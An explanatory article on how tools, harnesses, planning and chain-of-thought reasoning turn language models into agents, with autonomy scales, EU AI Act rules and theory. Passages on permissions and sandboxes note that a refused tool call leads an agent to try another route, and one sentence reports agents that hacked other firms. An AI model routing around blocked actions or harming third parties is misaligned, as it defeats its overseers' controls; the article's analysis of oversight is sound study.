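# How tool use, planning and reasoning increase the autonomy of general-purpose AI models

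## How a general-purpose model becomes an agent

A general-purpose AI model is a large language model trained for many tasks rather than built for one application. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. On its own, such a model produces text, and a person has to act on it. Over the past five years, developers have connected these models to software that acts on their output by searching the web, running programs, changing records and sending messages. The combined system, usually called an agent, consists of a model, tools (functions outside the model that it can call) and a harness (ordinary software that runs those calls and returns the results). Together they work in a loop towards a goal.

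The word "agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that it can cover a system that calls a tool, a system that pursues an objective over many steps, and a system that adapts over time. The leading companies also differ, with OpenAI emphasizing independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf") and Anthropic emphasizing the model's control over its own process and tool use.

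*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, separates three properties of agents that people often conflate. The action space is the set of things an agent can do in the world, as defined by its tools. Goal complexity is how high-level and long-running an objective the agent can break down and pursue, which depends on the model and its memory. Autonomy is how far the agent works without a person directing or approving its steps, which depends on how the system is configured. Two agents with identical tools can therefore differ widely in autonomy.

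### What the model does alone

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, a 2026 paper, begins its definition of a harness with the fact that a language model continues text, and adds that everything the model does depends on its context window. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, defines the window as the maximum number of tokens the model can use in one run, including both input and output. Tokens are the numbered fragments of text that the model works in. Codex sends the conversation so far with every request, so the model can refer back to something the user wrote an hour ago even though it starts each run afresh.

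Summaries, translations and general-knowledge questions need no tools, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. When a task involves other systems, a model without tools can only suggest a list of steps, and "you become its hands", as Granados (2026) writes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*. The user has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email. The model also can't see what happened at each step, so it has to infer it, and a wrong guess can waste hours of the user's time.

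### One tool call

Suppose a company returns 40 faulty parts to a supplier and bills the supplier $4,800, at $120 each. The supplier disputes the invoice, saying that only 30 parts arrived. An employee in accounts asks a model to look into it. The developer has given the model one tool, which looks up an invoice in the company's ledger.

Before the model runs, the application sends it a description of the tool along with the employee's request. OpenAI's *Function calling* lists the parts of such a description: a name, a note on when and how to use the tool, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments and their types. Here the only argument would be the invoice number. OpenAI's system inserts the description into the prompt in a syntax the model was trained on, so it takes up room in the context window like any other text. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start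 of a turn.

The model first writes a tool call instead of an answer. The call is a structured request containing the tool's name and the invoice number from the employee's message. Nothing has happened in the ledger yet, because the model "never runs anything on its own", in Anthropic's words. The harness reads the request, runs the lookup, and adds the resulting record to the conversation with an identifier that ties it to the call. It then runs the model again on the longer text, which now includes the amount and quantity billed, and the model writes either an answer or another call.

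The model receives a tool's description and its result, but never the code that produces the result. In Anthropic's tutorial *Build a tool-using agent*, a program offers the model a tool for creating calendar events, and the model writes a call for a half-hour meeting with two people. The program is not connected to a calendar and returns a fixed line reporting that the event exists. The model writes its final reply from that line as it would from a genuine result, and a stale or false result would enter the context in the same way.

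A developer's ability to inspect tool calls also depends on whose computer runs the tool. Usually the developer's own application runs it and can inspect each call first. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, and the model may search several times before the developer's application receives anything.

### The loop, and what ends it

Repeating the round trip makes a loop. In a short example from Anthropic, a programmer asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file. On the first turn, the model calls a tool that runs the tests, and three fail. On the second, it reads two files. On the third, it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all pass. On the fourth, it reports the fix in a sentence. The programmer never named the second file or the test command, because each step followed from the result before it. Longer runs work the same way,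 and Bolin writes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before it returns to the user.

The loop normally ends when the model outputs a message with no tool call. This does not show that the work is done, because the message may contain a report of success, an admission of failure or a question for the user. A developer who wants a firmer test has to build one into the harness, for instance by running a check before accepting the result.

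A developer can also limit the loop by capping the number of turns or the money spent. In the example above, a cap of two turns would have stopped the run before the edit. A run can slightly exceed its spending cap because Anthropic's software compares the total with the cap only after a response arrives, so the cost of that response and of any subordinate agents still working can push the total over. The loop also ends if the model refuses the request or reaches its output limit, or if a user interrupts it. Without a cap, the loop continues until the model stops calling tools, which can take a long time on a vague request such as "improve this codebase".

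### The harness: context, memory and permission

In Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code (its coding product) is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, a 2026 paper, a harness's jobs include determining what the model sees, which tools it may call, how to recover from failures and when the run may stop. Under that paper's definitions, a chatbot's one-shot answer is the limiting case of an agent, with one model call and no external action.

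Much of the work is managing the context, because every call and result makes the conversation longer. When the window is nearly full, the harness compacts the conversation by replacing older material with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. If an employee began with "ask me before you issue any credit", that instruction could be missing many calls later. Anthropic advises putting standing rules in a file that the harness reloads. Memory is similarly text that the harness keeps outside the context window and loads when needed. At the start of each session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory file, whichever comes first.

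A permission is what the harness or a connected system allows an agent to do, regardless of what the agent is able to do. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, also from 2026, sorts actions into those the harness allows automatically, those that need approval and those it prohibits. The paper distinguishes permissions from sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed-off area of the computer. The sandbox sets the outer boundary, and permissions determine what the agent may do inside it without asking. Either can fail while the other still works. Codex's sandbox, for example, covers only the tool with which Codex runs commands, and tools from other providers have to enforce their own limits.

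The loop continues after a tool call is refused. The model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. So a rule that blocks one route to an outcome does little to prevent that outcome if the agent has permission to use another route.

Agents now get many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools and data to agents. An MCP server is a small program that answers requests to list its tools and to run one of them. The maker of an accounting system can write a single server that works with every agent that supports the standard. These servers come with their own access rights. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. *Two Years of MCP Builders*, by two of MCP's lead maintainers (Soria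 Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), reports more than 700 million downloads of its developer kits in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Downloads indicate how many programs include the standard but don't measure how often agents use it.

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call. It leaves the product's developers to decide how people and the agent interact.

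### Reasoning and planning

Reasoning here means intermediate text that a model writes before it answers or acts. *Igniting Language Intelligence* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes the change as a move from mapping input directly to output to mapping input to a reasoning chain and then to output. At first, users got models to write these chains with prompts such as "Let's think step by step". Developers now usually improve the chains through reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that reach good results. An agent reasons between receiving one tool result and making the next call. If the ledger shows 40 parts and a warehouse email shows 30, the model can then work out that the difference is ten parts, or $1,200.

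Planning means choosing and ordering steps towards a goal, and revising them as results come in. A plan can be as simple as a list of tasks. Codex has a built-in tool that updates such a list without changing any files. The list matters because the model reads it on later runs. A plan can also give a person something to review. Claude Code, for example, has a mode in which the model explores and proposes a plan without editing the source files.

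### Where the loop came from

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) was an early example of a language model using a tool. It answered questions with the help of a text-based web browser, and its developers trained it on demonstrations and comparisons from human contractors. *ReAct* (2022) introduced a pattern of alternating thoughts and actions, using prompting alone. It expands the agent's set of available actions, *A*, to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language, so writing a thought counts as an action. A thought does not change the outside world, but it adds to the context the model uses to choose its next action. The prompts included a few worked examples in which people had written their thoughts alongside the actions they took. In 2023, researchers at Meta instead trained a model, Toolformer, on text with tool calls inserted in it, such as calls to a calculator.

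*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) casts doubt on how much ReAct's interleaving contributed. It varied the prompts on tasks including AlfWorld, a simulated household that the model navigates in text, and found that performance came mainly from the similarity between the worked examples and the test task. Trivial changes, such as using synonyms, could reduce performance. This is a serious objection to the prompting method, but it applies less to later models, which learn tool use in training. OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* describes models trained to use tools within their chain of thought, and Anthropic has optimized Claude on thousands of successful runs with the exact tool formats it publishes.

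Agent products in 2026 use the same loop as earlier agents but leave more of the supervision to software. In Claude Code, the model gathers context, acts, verifies the result and repeats. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in a mode where a classifier, rather than the user, reviews most actions and blocks risky ones. The user can still interrupt or switch to a mode that asks for approval before each file edit and command.

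### The disputed invoice in four stages

**(a) Text only.** The employee pastes the supplier's message into a chat. The model drafts a courteous reply and suggests comparing the invoice with the delivery records, which it cannot see. The system cannot change anything outside the chat. The employee finds the records, decides who is right, sends the reply and corrects the ledger.

**(b) Tools that read email and the ledger.** The model finds the invoice for 40 parts, then an email in which the warehouse lists 30 parts shipped, and recommends a credit of $1,200, an entry that cancels part of the invoice. Stein calls these "perception tools". With them, the system still cannot alter a record or contact anyone, but it does influence how the employee understands the case. The employee decides on the credit, issues it and writes to the supplier, but may do so without opening the records. A misreading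 by the model reaches the ledger only if the employee acts on it.

**(c) Tools that also send email and issue a credit.** Stein calls these action tools. The system can now change the company's books and what the supplier believes it is owed. In this version the harness requests approval before each of these actions, so the employee sees the $1,200 credit before it takes effect and, later, the email before it goes out.

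A tool's design can reduce the risk further. OpenAI gives the example of a refund tool that takes no arguments from the model because the application already has the order number and fills it in. If the application supplied the credit tool's invoice number in the same way, the model could still propose the wrong amount but could not credit the wrong invoice. Undoing a mistake is harder. Claude Code saves copies of files before it edits them, but no such checkpoint exists for actions on remote systems. The accounts department can reverse a credit with a second entry, but it cannot take back an email the supplier has already read.

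**(d) The same tools, with a plan and no approval between steps.** The employee writes "resolve this dispute". The model plans to find the invoice, check the quantity, issue any credit due and inform the supplier. It then carries out the plan in one run, revising it if a record is missing. The action space is the same as in (c), so the system can change the same things. The difference is a setting of the harness, and researchers place such settings on graded scales of autonomy. The employee chooses the goal and the permissions at the start and reads the report at the end. In between, the employee can interrupt the run, but only if they are watching it.

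If the warehouse email was about a different shipment, the employee in (c) has two chances to notice, at the credit and at the letter. In (d), the wrong quantity goes from the email into the ledger and on to the supplier in a single run, and the first thing the employee reads is that the dispute is settled.

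## What autonomy means and how it is graded

The last two versions of the invoice dispute differed only in whether the employee approved the credit and the email beforehand or read about them afterwards. Researchers have proposed several definitions and scales to describe such differences. These are conceptual, so no experiment can confirm them. A scale is useful if two people who apply it to the same agent reach the same grade, and if the grade helps them predict how the agent will behave or who will catch its mistakes.

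The idea of grading autonomy comes from older fields. Engineers grade self-driving cars by where the car can operate, who drives and who takes over when something goes wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) found similar criteria in scales for medical robots and aircraft: the environment, the difficulty of the task and the degree of human oversight. Researchers disagree about whether all of these are part of an AI agent's autonomy.

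### Autonomy, goal complexity and action space

Stein's three properties roughly match the components of the older scales: action space corresponds to the environment, goal complexity to task difficulty, and autonomy to human oversight. Stein compares existing products to support the claim that configuration, rather than tools, determines autonomy. Amazon and Apple configure Alexa and Siri to consult the user at most steps, while a user can configure Claude Code to complete many steps from one prompt or to skip permission requests altogether.

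Stein illustrates goal complexity by comparing two kinds of agent. Customer service agents built on older models such as GPT-4 typically handle simple requests and retain nothing from earlier ones, while research agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 make steady progress over long projects. Stein's example for action space is ChatGPT, which can read a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a Drive tool, a browser tool with login details, or a code tool with access tokens.

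The comparison of Alexa with Claude Code only weakly supports the claim about configuration, because the products also differ in their models and purposes. Claude Code's own settings are better evidence, since a user can change the number of approval requests and leave everything else the same. The definition is also ambiguous, because Stein calls autonomy the "ability" to fulfil tasks without external direction, and an ability depends on the model as well as the settings.

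*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement" and separates it from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision has low agency and high autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

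*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts their levels and adds a separate five-level scale of agency, meaning operational reach. In this scheme, whether someone can undo an action depends on the action itself and how hard it is to reverse in practice, not on who authorized it. If an employee approves the email to the supplier, a mistake is therefore less likely but no easier to undo.

### Five levels by the user's role

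Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by what is left for the user to do. To show that the level can change while the model, tools and computer stay the same, they describe one agent at each of their five levels. In every case, the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

| Level | User's role | What happens in the example | User's means of control |
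|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarizes reports on request | Full control of the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan; the agent reads reports while the user analyzes data | Can edit the plan and take over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks which literature to explore further | Can comment, pause the agent and request changes |
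| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses its own data, and asks for missing credentials and for approval of the report's format | Can approve, reject and resolve blockages |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report with code and figures | Can read logs and use an emergency off-switch |

Levels 3 and 4 differ in what the agent asks the user. A level 3 agent might ask what a report should contain, whereas a level 4 agent has already picked a format and asks only for approval. Giving approval is quick but easy to do badly. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of level 4, along with the difficulty of knowing which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

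"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes autonomy certificates. A third party, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool, because a new tool can change when the agent needs to consult its user.

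A certifier would need a test, and the result of the one that Feng and colleagues suggest, "assisted evaluation", depends partly on capability. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches the required success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, a user helps a little more in each round until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines its level. One agent can fail the first round because its harness is waiting for an approval, and another because its model is too weak to do the work, but the procedure could give both the same level. A better model would then raise the second agent's level even if its developers hadn't changed how it is designed to involve the user.

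### Separate grades for capability and permission

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) rates agents on two scales. It compares agents to employees, who may be fully able to do a task and still need a manager's approval. The capability scale runs from C1 to C5. At C1 a model returns a result when called, at C3 it completes tasks that people define, at C4 it plans and completes open-ended work from a goal, and at C5 it can run an entire operation. The permission scale runs from A1 to A5. At A2 the agent only advises. At A3 it acts under supervision, with approval, a way to reverse the action or some other safeguard. At A4 people set the goal and limits in advance and do not approve individual steps, and at A5 they set only policies.

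Reviewers grade capability first, and that grade caps the permission level, so a C3 system can receive A3 at most. They then consider the possible harm, whether people can reverse it and who would be accountable, and choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

Zheng and colleagues apply this to two systems in use at the company. One repairs gaps in drilling data. Each of its component agents is at C3, but together they detect a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair, which puts the whole system at C4. The company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is at C3 and only gives advice (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is in a well.

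These cases show that a large company can use the two scales to reach different decisions for different systems. They do not show that the lower permission levels prevented any harm, because Zheng and colleagues graded their own employer's systems and reported no error rates at other levels. The cap is only a rule for reviewers and is not technically enforced, so a less careful company could let a weak agent act without approval.

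### Scoring an agent from its code

If autonomy depends on configuration, an inspector should be able to assess some of it by reading the code. Cihon and colleagues tested this on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Their method scores the code without running the agent, which is cheaper than a live test and avoids the risk that the agent causes harm during one.

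The assessment scores five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two concern impact: the actions available (from conversation only to arbitrary code) and the environment (from tight limits to open access to the internet and the local computer). Three concern oversight: whether the agents' interactions follow a fixed course, how often the system consults a person, and whether anyone can see what it is doing. Many scores come from a single line of code. For example, AutoGen's human input setting determines whether the agent consults the user after every step, only about when to stop, or never.

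Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight could run arbitrary code, and seven received the highest score for working without consulting the user. GPT-Academic could run arbitrary code in an unconstrained environment but always consulted its user, while AutoTx had only preset tools, ran in a protected container and never consulted its user. This is limited evidence from real software that action space and human oversight can vary separately.

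The raters' agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.65 for human involvement. It was lowest, at 0.30, for the actions agents could take, partly because developers can add their own tools outside the framework. These actions matter a great deal for risk. The human-input setting can also mislead, because an application may have one agent that talks to the user while several others work behind it with no human input.

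Code inspection also misses behavior that appears only when the agent runs, including how users respond to it. The method counts impact as part of autonomy, whereas Stein, one of its creators, treats the action space as a separate property in the 2026 paper. An agent that gains a payment tool but still asks before every payment becomes more autonomous under the 2025 taxonomy but not under Stein's later definition.

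### Is autonomy a design choice?

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy independently of its capability and environment. For example, a highly capable agent can consult its user before each action, and a less capable one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. If this is right, a company can adopt a more capable model without giving up control, and a regulator can limit autonomy without limiting capability.

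Others hold that capability raises autonomy in practice. Lassiter and Bent cite Morris and colleagues (2023) for the view that systems reach higher levels of autonomy as their capability improves. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has graded a system's autonomy by how long the tasks it can do would take a human, from a few minutes to a week or a month. The practical argument is that people don't delegate long tasks to a system that cannot finish them, and that an employee who has to redo an agent's work gains nothing by letting it skip approvals.

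The invoice example can be used to test both positions. Suppose first that the model stays the same and only its permissions change. In one version, it needs approval for the credit and the email. In the other, it needs no approval between steps. The table shows where each version would fall on four scales. The oversight scale, by Simmler and Frischknecht (2021), is one of several that Cihon and colleagues compare.

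| What the scale grades | Approval before the credit and the email | No approval between steps |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (Simmler and Frischknecht) | 2 | 4 |
| Permission (Zheng and colleagues) | 3 | 4 |
| User's role (Feng and colleagues) | 4 | 5, or 4 if the agent still asks when blocked |
| Length of task (METR) | Same in both | Same in both |

The change of setting matters because it removes the employee's two chances to catch a mistake. The task-length scale does not measure this change, which supports Feng and colleagues. The table also shows that a phrase such as "level 3 autonomy" means little without the name of the scale, since an agent that asks before consequential actions can be at level 2, 3 or 4 depending on which is used.

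Now suppose that the permissions stay the same, with no approvals required, but the model is weaker. The agent might find the invoice, overlook the warehouse email and tell the supplier that no credit is due. It is still at level 5 by design, but the employee has to reopen the case, and after a few such failures would probably turn approvals back on or stop using the agent.

A stronger model has the opposite effect. Suppose the harness still requires approval for every credit and email, but the employee can now ask the agent to resolve all 60 disputes from the past quarter. If each ends in a credit and an email, the employee must give 120 approvals. The agent does far more work without direction, although its permissions haven't changed. If the employee starts approving without reading, the agent's practical autonomy rises again. A stronger model may also find a permitted route that a weaker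 one would have missed, so the same permissions can allow it to do more.

The two sides are therefore mostly right about different kinds of autonomy. Permitted autonomy is a design choice, and a better model does not change it by itself. The autonomy an agent exercises, meaning how much work it does before a person steps in, also depends on the model. None of these frameworks measures whether better models lead people to grant more permission.

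### How EU law uses these ideas

The EU's AI Act does not define "AI agent". The European Commission says the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are enough to cover agents, though it describes its thinking on agents as preliminary. Autonomy is part of the definition of an AI system, and the Act explains it in terms that cover both permission and capability: "independence of actions from human involvement" and "capabilities to operate without human intervention".

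The distinction matters more for the most advanced models. The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including testing the models, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. A model currently falls into this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), according to CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University. The Commission can also designate a model individually, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, these criteria include a model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access. The Commission considers that either factor can be decisive.

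The tool criterion is awkward to apply because a model has no fixed set of tools. The same model may have no tools in one product and access to a company's whole accounting system in another. The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models partly deals with this by treating versions with access to different tools as versions of the same model. The Code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a provider who follows it complies with the AI Act.

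The Code's safety and security chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, includes autonomy in two lists. One list, of model capabilities that may be sources of systemic risk, includes operating autonomously, long-horizon planning and using tools. The other covers "affordances", which include a model's configuration and the context in which its provider offers it. It includes access to tools and the level of human oversight, with "degree of model autonomy" as an example of the latter. A provider who signs the Code must therefore consider both what the model can do unaided and what its configuration and context let it do. Tests must also match the expected use, for instance with equivalent tools and an equivalent harness, so testing the bare model would not be enough if the provider plans to sell it as an agent.

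Regulators have only begun to apply these rules, which became enforceable on August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). By October, the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, according to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), which draws on Euronews coverage. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies in such cases.

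### What definitions can settle

Some disagreements about autonomy can be resolved by defining it more clearly. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that seeks approval after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click. A list of the actions that need approval describes the difference better than a single grade. The accounts department could write that its agent may read any invoice, must ask before issuing a credit and must never change a supplier's bank details. An inspector could then check that list against the settings of the harness and the accounting system.

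The list does not show how often the model finds the right warehouse email, whether the employee opens it before approving the credit, or whether the agent could reach the bank details through a browser, all of which must be measured. Capability grades have the same limitation. Zheng and colleagues place a system at C3 or C4 by judging whether it breaks an open-ended goal into steps, but a system can do that and still get many steps wrong.

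## What theory says tools and reasoning add

Theorists seek firmer conclusions than a reviewer's grade can provide. They replace the real system with a simplified mathematical one and prove what it can and cannot compute. Their results explain why reasoning and tools help, and why long tasks remain hard even for a model that gets nearly every step right. All of these results depend on assumptions, some of which do not hold for real agents.

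### Intermediate steps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes every position in the text in parallel, and the layers run one after another. A model therefore takes the same number of sequential steps to produce one token whether the problem is short or long.

A model's fixed stack of layers is a handicap when each step of a problem depends on the one before. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a list gives 1,000 shuffles of the cups. A person would work down the list and update the ball's position after each shuffle. A model that has to name the final cup immediately must do all its computation in one pass through its layers.

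Earlier proofs had shown that transformers that answer at once can solve only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>. These are problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, with the number of gates growing no faster than a fixed power of the input size. As far as anyone knows, the cup problem lies outside this class. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) asked what changes when the model can first write out its reasoning, or chain of thought. Because the model reads its own output back, it can write down the ball's position after each shuffle and do one update per step. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives the intuition that the network's depth limits the number of serial computations when there are no intermediate steps, and that *T* steps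 increase this limit to *T*.

The gain depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, *n*.

| Intermediate steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About log *n* | Little or nothing more; Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that benefits |
| About *n* | Anything a finite-state machine can do, including the five cups |
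| About *n*<sup>2</sup> | Whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine (its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved), so *t* tokens reproduce *t* steps. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and retrieves the symbol the machine wrote at that step.

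The claim that steps add power rests on the conjecture that TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than P, which was still unproven when Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) surveyed the field in August in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. If the two classes turned out to be equal, the theorems would no longer show a gain. A proof that TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller looks distant. It would require a proven minimum circuit size larger than every fixed power of the input size, for circuits of every fixed depth. For circuits with only two layers of threshold gates, the best proven minimum had stayed below the square of the input size for a decade, until *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) raised it above the square.

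Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also needs an idealized form of attention (the mechanism by which one position uses information from others), a slightly altered network layer, and numbers whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training would find them. They also say that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps probably takes too much computation to be practical.

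Real models, however, compute with fixed precision. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that a single transformer with this limit cannot do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, however much it writes first. This is because the numbers that encode a token's position eventually repeat, and the weight on any one token can shrink until it rounds to zero. But the same kind of transformer can carry out any computation a Turing machine can if it runs in a simplified version of a harness's loop, with an outside memory and a few simple tools. On each pass, the model decides whether to stop, a tool fetches the relevant piece of memory, the model computes one small step, and another tool writes the result back.

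Qiao and colleagues also tested the loop on arithmetic with three models. On expressions with 30 operations, the loop beat a single response by 18 to 35 percentage points. On short expressions it was sometimes worse, because every extra call gives the model another chance to make a mistake.

### What a code tool adds

It is not obvious what a tool adds if enough written reasoning can imitate any polynomial-time program. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) addresses this question with two proofs about a model that can run code.

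Both use the idea of a model's support, the set of complete outputs that the model has a non-zero probability of producing in response to a prompt. Most models give every token at least a tiny probability, so this set is too broad to be informative. Lin and Xu therefore work with the "empirical support", which contains only outputs with a probability of at least some threshold ε. They also adopt an earlier theorem that reinforcement learning on checkable answers cannot give a text-only model an output outside its original support, and only makes some existing outputs more likely than others. A tool's result enters the conversation from outside the model, so this limit does not apply to it.

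One half of the first proof is simple. A model with a tool can decline to use it, so it can still produce anything the text-only model can. To show that the tool adds something, Lin and Xu imagine a problem whose solution includes the output of a random oracle. This is a black box that assigns a random string of *m* bits to each input and always returns the same string for the same input. The model with the tool queries the box, while the text-only model has to guess. For a complete solution *y*, the two probabilities are related by

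*q*<sub>text</sub>(*y*) = *p*<sub>tool</sub>(*y*) × 2<sup>−*m*</sup>.

With a string of 20 bits, the text-only model is about a million times less likely to produce the solution. With a long enough string, the text-only model's probability of success falls below any threshold that the other model still meets.

Lin and Xu present the oracle as an idealized version of hash functions such as SHA-256. That comparison is weak, because SHA-256 is a public algorithm that a model could in principle work through in text. The argument applies better to information the model lacks. In the disputed invoice example, the quantity in the warehouse email corresponds to the random string, because the model can't work it out by reasoning but can find it with a single lookup.

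The second proof covers computations that a model could do in text and depends on how many tokens they take. Lin and Xu treat all outputs that carry out the same algorithm as one strategy. A strategy is in the model's feasible support if the model can produce at least one version of it within a given token budget, which covers the prompt, the model's own text, and everything that passes to and from the tools. A Python loop that checks every number up to 10 million takes a few dozen tokens, while writing out the same checks at ten tokens each would take 100 million. For any budget, there is a problem large enough that solving it in text would exceed the budget while the program stays short, so the model with the tool has strategies that the text-only model can't carry out within the budget.

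This holds only when the model has no shortcut it can work through in text. For example, a model can add up the numbers from 1 to 10 million with a formula, so it doesn't need a loop. The data must also stay outside the conversation. A short program can solve 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns if it reads the million coefficients from a file, but a model that had to type them in would run out of tokens.

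A short program is of little use unless something runs it reliably. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave six models 40 kinds of algorithmic task and compared three ways of solving them. Reasoning in ordinary language produced 17.2% correct answers, writing a program and then simulating it in text produced 17.4%, and running the same programs in Python produced 48.8%. Almost all of the gain therefore came from running the programs outside the model rather than from expressing the solution as code. Most of the models were small or are now old, so the gap may be narrower for current ones.

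The step where the model simply declines the tool is a weak point, because it describes what a model could do, and a model trained to use tools may behave differently. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) found that a code tool raised the share of correct final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points but made the reasoning less coherent, and that this loss of coherence grew as the model called the tool more often. In Lin and Xu's own experiments, the model with the tool failed on a few problems that the text-only model had solved.

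### The arithmetic of long tasks

The theorems about chains of thought take for granted that every step is correct. Real models make mistakes, and on a long task even rare mistakes matter. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task. Then *n* steps succeed with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. Setting this equal to a required success rate *s* gives the longest task that the agent can complete at that rate:

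*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

| Step accuracy (*p*) | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | Less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes can complete tasks about ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes from this that shrinking gains on short tests are compatible with exponential growth in the length of task a model can finish. For example, an improvement from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it doubles the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, from 69 steps to 138.

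The result also depends on what counts as one task. In the earlier batch of 60 invoice disputes, each dispute takes four steps. If one mistake makes the whole batch fail, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 9% chance of success, because it must get all 240 steps right. If each dispute counts separately, the agent has a 96% chance on each and would settle about 58 of the 60 correctly on average.

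Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used time instead, drawing on METR's records of how long 170 tasks took human experts. Ord assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. On this assumption, it makes no difference whether one treats an hour's work as a single task or as six ten-minute tasks. Success declines with length as radioactivity declines with time, and each agent has a half-life, *T*<sub>50</sub>, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its chance of success on a task of length *t* is

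*S*(*t*) = 0.5<sup>*t*/*T*<sub>50</sub></sup>.

An agent with a half-life of 16 hours completes a 16-hour task 50% of the time. The task length it can complete 80% of the time is 16 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 5 hours. At 90% it is about 2.4 hours, at 99% about 14 minutes, and at 99.9% less than a minute and a half. These lengths are how long the tasks take a human, and the agent may be much faster. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, because the agent has to succeed at both halves, so it completes a 32-hour task 25% of the time.

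### Where the assumptions fail

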